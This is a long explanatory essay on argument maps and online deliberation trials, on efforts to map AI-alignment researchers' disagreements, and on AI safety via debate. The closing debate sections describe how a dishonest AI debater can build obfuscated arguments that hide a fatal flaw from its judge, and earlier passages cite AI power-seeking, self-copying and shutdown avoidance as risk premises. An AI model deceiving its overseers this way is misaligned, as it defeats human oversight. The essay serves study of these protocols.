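Klein writes that two part-time moderators were enough, but Iandoli and Zollo (2010), in *Mediating debate through on-line large-scale argumentation*, stress that the map needed substantial moderation. They count 160 members and around 5,000 posts in three weeks, so they and Klein may be describing the same trial with different counting rules. They also found that users talked a lot outside the map, possibly because it left no room for ordinary conversation.

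The Deliberatorium did better at Intel, where contributions were voluntary. A single moderator needed very little effort to manage a discussion of company computing policy among 73 contributors. After an earlier Intel discussion of another subject on an ordinary web forum, a team spent over 160 hours summarising the 1,000 posts. The map saved Intel most of that work because the contributors had organised their points as they wrote them.

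### A map and a forum in the same party

Supporters of the Deliberatorium had no good comparison with a forum until 2012, when a group within Italy's centre-left Democratic Party agreed to a randomised trial. Klein, Spada and Calabretta, in *Enabling Deliberations in a Political Party Using Large-Scale Argumentation*, called it the first systematic comparison of its kind. The researchers divided 640 volunteers at random into four equal groups, balanced for age, education and similar traits. Two groups used the Deliberatorium and two used a forum with the same general appearance. For three weeks they discussed which electoral law Italy should adopt. Klein, Spada and Paulson, in *From Shouting Matches to Argument Maps*, report these results:

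| | Forum | Map |
|---|---|---|
| Average logins per user | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| Ideas | 290 | 78 |
| Moderators' hours during the discussion | 3 | 42 |
| Hours spent turning the result into a map | 160 | none |

People often use "success" to mean that many people took part, that they produced a good map, or that the discussion changed a decision. The trial had a different result on each of these three measures.

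Of the 640 volunteers, 373 logged in at least once and 194 wrote something. The researchers had expected the extra work to drive map users away, but they found no significant difference between the map and the forum in how many users kept coming back. Participedia's *Combined Application of Deliberatorium and Doparie in Italy* (2015) notes that the volunteers knew they were in a research project, which may have made them more patient. *Supporting argumentation in online political debate* (Iandoli, Quinto et al., 2017) reports more activity overall in the forum, whose users also rated the collaboration more highly and felt that they understood one another better. The difference in mutual understanding is a concern because the map is supposed to make other people's reasoning clear, although only 95 people answered the survey.

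How good the result was depends on what the party wanted. The map had more than twice as many arguments per idea, and fewer people argued only for their own proposals. But the forum produced 3.7 times as many ideas, so it also had more arguments in total unless the map had at least 3.7 times as many per idea. Klein, Spada and Paulson recommend a forum for collecting new ideas and a map for weighing a few known options. The Copenhagen students had come to much the same view of QOC.

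The map took 14 times as many moderator hours as the forum, and most of those hours fell in the first week. Turning the forum's contents into a map took another 160 hours, so starting with a map took less time overall only if the party wanted one at the end. A party content to read the forum would have saved 39 hours by using it instead.

The trial was advertised to volunteers as research that would have limited effect on the party's programme. They voted on the electoral laws in the final week, but the vote was not binding, and Participedia calls the effect on the party unclear. It adds that Klein himself thought the tool was better at generating ideas than at producing decisions.

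### Does a map make people more polite?

In the Italian trial, the forum posts were about twice as toxic on average as the map posts, according to Google's Perspective software. The moderators may have caused this difference, because they checked every map post before others saw it. *The Medium is the Message* (Klein, 2025) reports another randomised trial, which removed that explanation by having no moderators. More than 400 people in each group, nearly all in Britain, discussed newspaper articles on subjects such as vaccination and white extremism.

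The forum group wrote 915 posts with an average toxicity of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the map group wrote 812 with an average of 0.14. Posts scoring above 0.3 were twice as common in the forum. Klein's explanation is that people in a forum benefit from attracting attention as new posts pile up, whereas a map shows every point on a topic side by side, so they gain less from extreme language.

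This is plausible, but the software may partly be measuring style. Klein mentions that it gives a very low score to the sarcastic "I can see that you are a quote unquote expert" and a high one to a sympathetic comment that quotes an insult. People filling in a box marked "argument" may write more formally without being any more respectful. Both averages were also low. The trial does show that several hundred people will write in an argument map, since they posted only 11% less than the forum group. But Klein does not report how many of the map posts were in the right place, so we can't tell whether people can build a good map without moderators.

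No one has documented lasting use after any of these trials. Klein says thousands of people have used the Deliberatorium, but most seem to have done so in trials with partner organisations. The Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of such projects, lists the platform as inactive (*The Deliberatorium*, 2021).

### Kialo and Debategraph

Debategraph, a public mapping site from the late 2000s, worked like a wiki. Anyone could edit a map, choosing from a fairly large set of item and link types. The Independent, a British newspaper, put some Debategraph maps on its website, but Debategraph never gained a large public following.

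Kialo, which opened in 2017, requires much less of its users. A debate starts from a thesis such as "Cities should ban private cars", and every claim below it is a pro or a con of the claim directly above. Each claim has to be short and make only one point. The person who starts a debate can appoint others to run it, and in public debates newcomers usually suggest claims for these people to accept, edit or reject. Readers can vote on how much impact each claim has. Ana's reply about quotation marks would be a con under Ben's con and wouldn't need a new issue.

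Computer scientists have used Kialo mainly as a source of well-organised arguments. Durmus, Ladhak and Cardie (2019), in *The Role of Pragmatic and Discourse Context in Determining Argument Impact*, collected over 47,000 claims on 741 topics. They found that a program predicted readers' votes on a claim's impact better when it also had the claims leading up to it. This supports the basic idea of a map, since it means readers judge a claim partly by what it answers.

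Skitalinskaya, Klaff and Wachsmuth (2021), in *Learning From Revisions*, collected more than 377,000 pairs of earlier and later versions of Kialo claims. Kialo users evidently do a lot of tidying, work that design teams usually refused to do. But the collection doesn't show how many people did this work, and a few enthusiasts may have done most of it. Both studies also describe claims that a debate's editors accepted, so they reveal little about the people who tried the site and left.

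Kialo is probably the best example of the public mapping arguments voluntarily. The company also offers a free version for schools, where a teacher sets the debate and students have less choice about taking part.

### Voting without replying

Polis, which a small Seattle company began developing in 2012, leaves out argument. Participants see one short statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can add their own statements for others to vote on, but they can't reply to anyone. The software groups people who vote alike and looks for statements that all the groups support.

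Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain how it scores them. For each group, it adds 1 to the number who agreed and divides by the number who voted plus 2, so that a handful of votes can't produce an extreme score. It then multiplies the groups' results together. Suppose one group has 100 members and another has 20:

- Statement A wins over 90 of the first group and 4 of the second. Its score is 91/102 × 5/22, or about 0.20.
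- Statement B wins over 70 and 14. Its score is 71/102 × 15/22, or about 0.47.

Statement A has more support overall, 78% to B's 70%, but B scores much higher because both groups like it, which a simple majority vote would not have shown.

People vote far more than they map arguments. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of the Bowling Green, Kentucky, area cast more than a million votes on ideas for its future. Voting takes a few seconds and requires no notation, so its popularity fits the view that cognitive overhead keeps people away from argument maps.

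But Polis avoids the overhead by not recording people's reasons. If 80% of a company's staff agreed that "the export should use JSON", nobody could tell from the votes whether they wanted nested records or had had trouble with commas. The votes also wouldn't show that the finance staff's objection had an answer. The popularity of Polis shows that people will give opinions when it's easy, but not whether recording arguments could be made as easy.

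### Software as chair and as drafter

Researchers at Stanford University took the opposite approach and let people talk without anyone classifying what they say. *Achieving Parity with Human Moderators*, by Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues, describes their platform, which puts 5 to 15 people in a video call with an agenda but no human moderator. The software keeps a queue of speakers, limits their time and nudges those who have been silent. When participants feel they have covered a subject, they can propose moving on.

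About 150 people in Japan used the platform to discuss solar energy. They rated the process about as highly as participants in an earlier face-to-face event in Japan rated theirs, and men and women took part more equally. However, the researchers did not assign people to the two events at random, and they were assessing their own platform. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) reports dozens of deliberations on the platform between 2018 and 2025. The software chairs the discussions, which is only part of what Dana did in the file-format meeting, and participants have no argument map at the end.

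Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, does more of the writing. *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests with more than 5,000 people in Britain, mostly in groups of about five. Each member privately wrote an opinion on a public policy question. A language model drafted several possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system showed the group the drafts with the most predicted support. The members criticised the winning draft, and the language model then revised it.

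Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time. Agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points on average after the process. The revised statements also gave weight to the minority's criticisms and did not simply repeat the majority view.

The 56% is a modest lead, and the human mediators were ordinary participants with a financial incentive to do well, not professionals like Conklin. The group members also never spoke to one another. Still, they avoided nearly all of the work that made IBIS hard, because they wrote and read plain prose. The result is a statement that most of the group can accept, but it doesn't show which objection answered which argument.

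### When somebody has agreed to listen

The format of a deliberation seems to have very little influence on whether it changes a decision. The Italian forum was as easy to use as any other forum, but it affected party policy no more than the map did.

Polis owes much of its reputation to Taiwan, where the government minister Jaclyn Tsai had asked volunteer programmers to help design a public consultation process called vTaiwan. In 2015 participants used it to consider how to regulate Uber. After the Polis vote, officials, taxi drivers and the company discussed the most widely supported statements at a meeting that anyone could watch online. The government then drew up rules that followed those statements in several respects. In 2018 the organisers reported that, by their own count, vTaiwan had handled 26 issues and about 80% had led to government action. However, they were free to choose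 issues on which officials already wanted help.

Deliberative Polling, the method behind the Stanford platform, shows the same thing without Polis. It requires a lot of effort from a random sample of citizens, who read briefing papers, discuss them in small groups and question experts. Over a series of these polls in Texas, support for paying higher electricity bills to fund renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%, and Gelauff and colleagues report that this eventually influenced the state's energy policy. Mongolia passed a law requiring such a poll before any change to its constitution.

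## Mapping disagreements among AI alignment researchers

Several groups have tried to map disagreements among alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Like the builders of the public platforms, these groups found that many people liked the idea but few would do the work. This happened even though alignment researchers seem like ideal users of argument maps, because they already write out long chains of reasoning, attach probabilities to their beliefs, and disagree about whether AI is likely to cause human extinction.

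### Arbital

In 2014 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), approached the programmer Alexei Andreev with a proposal for a site to organise knowledge. Andreev recalls in *Arbital postmortem* (2018) that he looked into similar earlier projects, found nearly all of them defunct, and declined. He changed his mind in January 2015, partly because he trusted Yudkowsky's judgment.

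Arbital was supposed to begin by explaining difficult ideas, in a sequence of pages suited to what each reader already knew, and to host debates later. Yudkowsky designed it and Andreev wrote the code. MIRI received a private version at the end of 2015, but for many months Yudkowsky was the only person there who used it. The team feared that a site about AI safety alone would not be widely respected, so it concentrated on mathematics. At the site's peak, about a dozen regulars each wrote a few pages a week, and 50 to 200 people a day read them. About nine investors put in $300,000, most of them because of Yudkowsky.

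The team then turned to debate. Each claim got its own page, where users could give it a probability or say how far they agreed, and bloggers could link to the same claim from different posts. Users had to do much less than with IBIS, since they didn't have to decide whether a remark was an issue or an argument. But Andreev concluded that almost everyone, himself included, wanted better online debate but wouldn't put in any work to get it. In 2017 his two colleagues left and he burned out, and he eventually closed the company and gave the software to MIRI. LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers, imported Arbital's contents in 2025.

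One person invited to write for Arbital explained in a comment why they never did. On a question-and-answer site for mathematics, they could help a particular person and get thanked within hours. An Arbital page would have had no particular reader, and whether it made sense would have depended on other people's pages. This is another example of Grudin's problem, even though the community cared a good deal about the project's aims.

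Arbital was a poor test of debate mapping. The team spent most of its time on explanations, had nobody whose job was to find users, and built many features for Yudkowsky that even he did not use.

### Modeling Transformative AI Risks

In 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew a diagram of the main disagreements about AI risk. A team led by Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander set out to expand it in the Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project. An arrow on their map means that the answer to one question affects how probable the answers to another are. For example, whether advanced AI will act as an agent affects whether it is likely to redesign itself. That affects how suddenly its abilities might grow, which affects the chance of a catastrophe. McCall's PHI had linked issues in much the same way, but without probabilities.

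The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory funded the project for one year. Some of the team worked as volunteers, and several continued afterwards with some grant money. They built the map from published work and conversations with experts. The summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), presents the map and a first software version that can accept probability estimates.

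The software was a barrier to wider use because the map ran in Analytica, a modelling program whose free version could not edit large models. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of a student thesis on automating the project's work, estimates that each model took 200 to 400 hours of expert time and had to be almost completely rebuilt to include new research. It adds that the experts whose arguments the team had modelled often couldn't use the results without help. The student was promoting an automated replacement, and so had a reason to stress these problems. Still, there is little sign that the people whose disputes the map described went on to use it in their arguments.

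### One argument in six premises

Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, took a simpler approach in a report he made public in 2021. He divided one argument for AI catastrophe into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones were true:

| By 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that plan and act strategically at a high level | 65% |
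| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in very harmful ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of these figures is about 5%. The format lets readers see exactly how changing an estimate would change the result. A reader who accepts every figure except the third, and puts that one at 80%, gets about 10%.

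More people used Carlsmith's six-step argument than used Arbital's claims. Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews of it, and the MTAIR team built it into a demonstration of their software. Nate Soares of MIRI went through the same six steps and arrived at an estimate of roughly 77%. His answers differed from Carlsmith's on nearly every premise, so the format showed where they disagreed but gave them no single point to settle. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% in 2022.

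A chain like this can also mislead, because people hesitate to give any premise a probability close to 100%. Six cautious answers of 80% multiply to only 26%. Splitting the argument into twelve premises would probably have produced an even lower figure, without any new evidence.

### Looking for a crux

Most of what an argument map contains doesn't matter to the people arguing. A crux is a claim that would change someone's conclusion if they changed their mind about it, so two people who find one can ignore the rest of the map.

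*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) uses language models to extract and compare the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. Two of those guests provide a worked example. The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks people exaggerate the catastrophic risks of AI, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can keep a superintelligent system under control forever. They gave separate interviews, so the search below is a reconstruction.

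LeCun concludes that gradual development and countermeasures can manage the risks, while Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. These conclusions may be compatible, because people manage many risks without a guarantee. A mediator would have to ask Yampolskiy whether he would accept, say, a 99.9% chance of safety. If he would, and he thinks it achievable, much of the dispute disappears.

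Suppose he wouldn't. The next step is to find premises that clash, and Koçak and colleagues identify three basic ones:

- LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Yampolskiy expects systems that go on improving and eventually modify themselves.
- LeCun thinks many well-behaved AI systems could contain a bad one. Yampolskiy thinks there would be no second chance.
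- LeCun points out that people have always developed countermeasures to new technology. Yampolskiy doubts that this helps when the first failure is final.

Koçak and colleagues found four more disagreements, but all of them would go away if the two men agreed about the pace of progress, so pace is a good place to start.

Whether people could recover from a failure may still not be a crux. LeCun has three separate arguments for his conclusion, so he could give up one and keep his opinion. Yampolskiy has a single argument that depends on every step, and it would fail if he came to think that people could recover. Recovery is therefore more likely to be a crux for him than for LeCun, and a search for one claim that would change both their minds may fail even if both are reasonable.

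The last step is to agree on something observable. This is feasible for the pace of progress, which researchers can measure, but very hard for the question of whether people can recover, because the most convincing evidence that they can't would be the catastrophe itself.

Koçak and colleagues compared thousands of pairs of opposing arguments about existential risk that people had made on a podcast. They found that about two-thirds of the basic disagreements concerned forecasts or causes, and only 11% concerned values. This is encouraging because evidence can in principle settle a forecast, but the researchers did not ask anyone what would change their mind.

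### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a large forecasting tournament, which Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. Specialists and superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) discussed threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much.

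The follow-up, in April and May 2023, focused on AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The 11 "concerned" participants were all specialists, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks, both groups read, wrote forecasts and talked online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31.

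At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. The gap shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. However, many participants said the arguments in the project were not what had changed their estimates.

The participants also looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap by only about 5% on average, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for the median pair.

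Even a good crux may do little to narrow a disagreement. Suppose a concerned participant is at 20%, thinks the evaluators are as likely as not to find such abilities, and would drop to 1% if they didn't. To be consistent, this person must rise to 39% if they did, because the average of 1 and 39 is 20. A sceptic who stays at 0.1% either way would then be 0.9 or 38.9 points away, for an average gap of 19.9 points, the same as before. The question is a crux for the concerned participant, who still has no reason to expect the answer to bring the two closer. The gap can shrink on average only if the sceptic would move too, or if the two expect different results.

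The groups' best cruxes also mostly differed. The concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment research, and the sceptics about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. Commonly discussed subjects, such as AI's near-term economic effects, weren't strong cruxes for either group.

Misunderstanding seems to explain little of this disagreement, because the Institute found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. However, a commenter noticed that the sceptics' summary omitted the first point in the concerned group's own summary, that survival requires many things to go right. The groups also agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Both gave around a 90% chance that AI would be more capable than people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of some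 very bad outcome from AI and the concerned group 40%. They disagreed mainly about speed. One group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the other's was 2450.

The Institute traced much of the remaining disagreement to broader assumptions. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed to the large mammals that humans had wiped out and put more trust in long theoretical arguments. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds.

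### The conversations of 2021

In late 2021, MIRI took a much less structured approach and published long typed conversations between its researchers and people who disagreed with them. In several, Yudkowsky argued with Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher, about whether AI would transform the world suddenly or over several years of visible, accelerating growth.

After arguing at length about evolution, economics and past technologies, Christiano and Yudkowsky found one small prediction they disagreed on. Christiano put the chance that an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved gold-medal scores. Since Yudkowsky had thought this at least twice as likely, a reader who had found the two men equally credible could reasonably now favour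 Yudkowsky by about two to one. Their conversations were about the fate of the world, however, and this is only modest evidence about one competition.

It is hard to tell what else people gained, because MIRI, unlike the Institute, did not collect forecasts before and after. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote long summaries of some of the conversations, which suggests that readers were interested but found the originals hard to read. Andreev had earlier called a different exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano the best recent example of a debate made useful to the public. A third researcher, Jessica Taylor, mediated that exchange and wrote up the result. Her role resembled that of Conklin's facilitator, except that she produced prose instead of a map.

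The transcripts preserve things a map would lose, such as a misunderstanding and the three attempts it took to clear it up. Readers probably learn more about how Yudkowsky thinks from these exchanges than from a list of his premises, but they have to sort the arguments themselves to judge whether he is right.

### What moved forecasts in 2026

In November 2026 many people did change their minds, at least about timing. METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, with access to internal data and staff. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving on a combined set of tests 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also guessed, with great uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the current extra speed.

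The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI is making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise (the extra speed is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7). They now all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as an AI that a company would rather have alone than the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The forecasters name the METR report as the largest single influence.

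This group already had an unusually explicit model of AI progress, with stated parameters that anyone could dispute. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) had used it the previous December to predict full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. In August 2026 even Kokotajlo's version gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one METR's figures implied. The model failed to predict the evidence but showed how surprising it was. The explicit structure was useful here because the group had a number to put into it. Lifland and colleagues kept only the model's scenarios that matched METR's figures, then read off a new date.

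*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that others have also changed their views, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expecting superintelligence by 2030 and Christiano seeing a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz argues that people should have listened sooner, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months. If he is right, people needed to hear the same information from a source they trusted, which fits the Institute's finding about peers.

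But most of these people already took AI risk seriously, and Mowshowitz notes that many sceptics remain. The forecasts that changed were also mainly about when powerful AI will arrive. The two groups in the 2023 study disagreed mostly about what would happen after that, and a measurement of Anthropic's pace gives little evidence about it.

### Tacit judgment or too little work?

One reading of this history is that maps can't resolve such disputes because the disputes rest on tacit judgment. The 2023 study is the strongest evidence for this reading. Its participants understood one another and had weeks to talk, but their estimates still ended up more than a hundredfold apart, and they differed in how much they trusted long arguments at all. Even when a map records a premise such as "the world usually changes slowly," it can't record the lifetime of examples that makes someone believe it.

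The other reading is that nobody has tried hard enough. Arbital's debate pages were tried for only a few months and had hardly any users. MTAIR had one year of institutional funding. If the median hours are typical, the 22 participants in the 2023 study spent about 1,200 hours in total, less than one person-year. Engineers may spend 50 person-years on the safety case for one aircraft, and a regulator expects it. Alignment researchers have had no comparable reason to finish a map, and a map earns them less credit than an essay under their own name.

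A lack of labour explains very well why Arbital and MTAIR faded. It explains the 2023 result less well, because the sceptics put in more than twice as many hours as the concerned group and changed their estimate by only 0.02 percentage points. The tournament's four months and incentives had not helped either. More time might have produced better cruxes, but the Institute notes that if one question could greatly reduce such a disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

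However, none of these projects tested a map on the people in the dispute. The Institute's participants exchanged forecasts and arguments, MTAIR's team mapped other people's views, and Koçak and colleagues hope mainly to help onlookers. A fair test would have several pairs of opposed researchers map their disagreement, with a skilled facilitator, a few months and a good reason to finish, and compare them with pairs who only talked. If tacit judgment is the main obstacle, the mapping pairs should describe each other's views more accurately but disagree about as much as before.

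## How AI debate works, and how far it resembles an argument map

Alignment researchers had little reason to finish a map of their disagreements, but developers can reward an AI system for arguing well, and AI debate relies on such rewards. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge unaided.

### The rules of the game

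Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A person reads the exchange and decides which system gave more true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning one system gains exactly what the other loses, and training makes each better at winning. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false answer just because the other gave the true one.

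Suppose two debaters disagree about which format the customer export should use, and one argues for CSV and the other for JSON. The CSV debater says that the finance staff can't easily open JSON in Excel. The JSON debater replies that the finance staff won't be reading the files. The judge can settle that with a phone call, without having to consider commas or nested records. If the CSV debater instead replied by praising something else about CSV, the judge should treat that as conceding the point about Excel and therefore losing the debate. Otherwise a debater could keep changing the subject until the judge had to read the whole map.

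The proposal depends on the conjecture that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, liars will tend to lose and training will favour honesty. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether it holds for a given kind of question and judge. If the training works, developers can use the system without holding debates, and its users would get an answer with no record of an argument.

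### What a weak judge can decide

One of Irving and colleagues' examples is counting prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below one million, but suppose a debater called Alice claims there are 78,499. The judge can't count them all, but can ask her for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If these add up to her total, at least one of them is wrong, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half in two, and so on. After about 20 splits only one number remains, and Alice loses when the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge only has to do some addition and this one easy test. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no winning reply.

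The general result concerns a judge that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Working alone, such a judge can answer the questions in a class called P. If an AI system supplies a solution for the judge to check, the judge can handle NP, the questions whose solutions are easy to check once found. Debate extends this to PSPACE, all the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

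Stated exactly, the theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge H such that perfect play, in a debate of polynomially many statements, gives the right answer. The answer to a question q is yes exactly when

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = yes.

In words, Alice can make an opening statement (x₁) such that, whatever Bob replies (x₂), she can make a further statement (x₃), and so on until the judge says yes.

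The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge is an algorithm that never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues offer it only as an analogy. It gives a reason to hope that a judge can supervise far more capable debaters, but it can't show that people are good enough judges. Irving and colleagues worry, for instance, that someone who already believes a false opening statement might reject any rebuttal.

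### Six claims out of 364

If a claim rests on three subclaims, and each of those rests on three more, down to a depth of five, the full map has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 claims, 243 of them at the bottom. A debate that follows one disputed branch takes the judge through six claims, one at each level, or 16 if the judge also sees the other two subclaims at each step. At depth ten, the map would have 88,573 claims and the branch 11.

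*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this saving. One debater writes down the result of every step in a computation, and the other points to a step that is wrong. The judge reads only the pointer, that step's result and its two inputs. For a computation of about a million steps, the judge reads 23 bits, 20 to identify the step and three to check it. The paper shows that for any problem debate can solve efficiently, the judge needs to read only about log *n* bits, where *n* is the length of the question. This result again assumes that the debaters are all-powerful and the judge never errs.

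Debate therefore divides an argument much as a map does, but it assigns the work differently from IBIS:

| | IBIS map | AI debate (2018 version) |
|---|---|---|
| Who divides the argument | The participants or a facilitator | The debaters |
| Who chooses what the reader sees | The reader | The debaters, by disputing a claim |
| Who gains from the work | Often somebody else, later | The debater who wins |
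| What the reader never sees | Whatever nobody recorded | Nearly everything the debaters didn't dispute |
| How it ends | No rule | A limit on statements, then a verdict |

AI debate addresses several of the reasons people gave up on argument maps. The debaters divide the argument into parts, and training rewards them directly for doing it, which largely removes Grudin's problem of unequal benefit. The judge reads ordinary sentences and never has to decide whether a remark is an issue or an argument.

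But the judge can't browse the whole argument as a map's reader can. A reader of the file-format map could spot the unanswered question about nested records, but a judge would hear of it only if a debater expected to win by mentioning it. The judge must also decide the last claim without most of its context. Irving and colleagues give an example they expected readers to find unsettling, a dispute over one line in a proof thousands of pages long, where the judge has to check that the line follows from others without knowing what most of the words mean.

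Skipping 358 claims is safe only if the opponent would have objected to a false one. In the prime-counting game, Bob can always object to a false claim, because the theorem lets him count the primes himself.

### A flaw that nobody can find

Real debaters have limited computing power. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics problems under rules like these. The dishonest side could often build an obfuscated argument, one with a fatal error that neither side could locate, even though the honest debater knew the conclusion was wrong.

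Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, but they don't reveal its factors, and nobody has published them. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the number has no factors, arguing that there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false. But a debater who could reliably tell which one, each time the range is split, could factor the number, and much of internet security relies on nobody being able to do that.

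Barnes and Christiano doubted that this trick would work, because the honest debater could explain that finding a number's factors is much harder than testing whether they exist. The physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones, and Barnes and Christiano describe a method for constructing them. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats the process. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has made enough false assumptions to prove almost anything.

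Suppose one of the 243 bottom claims in the map of 364 claims is false, and that this makes every claim above it on its branch false too. An honest debater who can't tell where the error is has to guess among three subclaims five times, so the chance of reaching the error is 1 in 243, the same as picking a bottom claim at random.

The judge can't side with a debater just for saying that an argument must contain a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument. Checking a few steps may not show whether the argument is flawed, since almost every step in a flawed argument can be right.

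Barnes and Christiano concluded that, with debaters limited to polynomial time, judges can trust only answers in a class called MA. Roughly, these are answers with a written proof that a checker could verify directly in polynomial time, using some randomness. This is a severe limitation because experts are often rightly confident of things they couldn't prove to a layperson step by step. McCall's architecture student had a similar difficulty, and a capable AI system may too if it has learned concepts that its judge lacks.

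### Writing out the whole argument

One reply is to stop skipping claims. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), a debater writes out the complete argument in steps that a person could check. The opponent points to one bad step, and people judge only that step. In the example, the debater would write out all 364 claims, and the honest opponent could check them one by one without having to guess.

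"Doubly efficient" means that the work is manageable for both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the argument is.

The protocol also allows for people disagreeing with one another. Suppose a debater is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out as badly designed. It has to predict what share of people would agree that the study is badly designed, say three-quarters. If the opponent objects, several people look at the study, and the debater wins if about three-quarters of them agree. The theorem requires that the final result not be too sensitive to these opinions. If the share of people who agree shifted by one percentage point on every such question, the chance of a final "yes" could shift by at most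 K points, where K is a fixed number. The number of judgments required grows with K². Under this condition, a correct claim wins at least 60% of the time and an incorrect one at most 40%, and repeating the debate widens the gap.

The main drawback is the length of the written argument. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a computation that is short for an AI system can become far too long to write out when it is broken into steps that people can judge. Debate was meant to avoid this problem by following only one branch of the argument.

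### Estimating instead of finding the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) again follows one branch but gives the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how probable each one is and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and splits that one next. At each level, she gains points if Bob's new estimates conflict with his previous one in the direction she predicted. At the bottom level, human judgment replaces Bob's estimates.

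Suppose Alice has an error somewhere among the 243 bottom claims and can't find it either. Bob says one of her three subclaims is false and gives each a one-in-three chance of being the false one. If he does this at every level, he gives the bottom claim they reach a 1-in-243 chance of being false. That claim is very probably true, so his estimate is off by less than half a percentage point. Alice now gains almost nothing from hiding an error unless she knows where it is.

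This works only for arguments in which a small chance of error in each subclaim doesn't create a large chance of error in the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε. For example, ρ is 3 if a conclusion needs all three of its subclaims, because any one error overturns it, but 1.5 if it needs any two of the three, because overturning it takes two errors.

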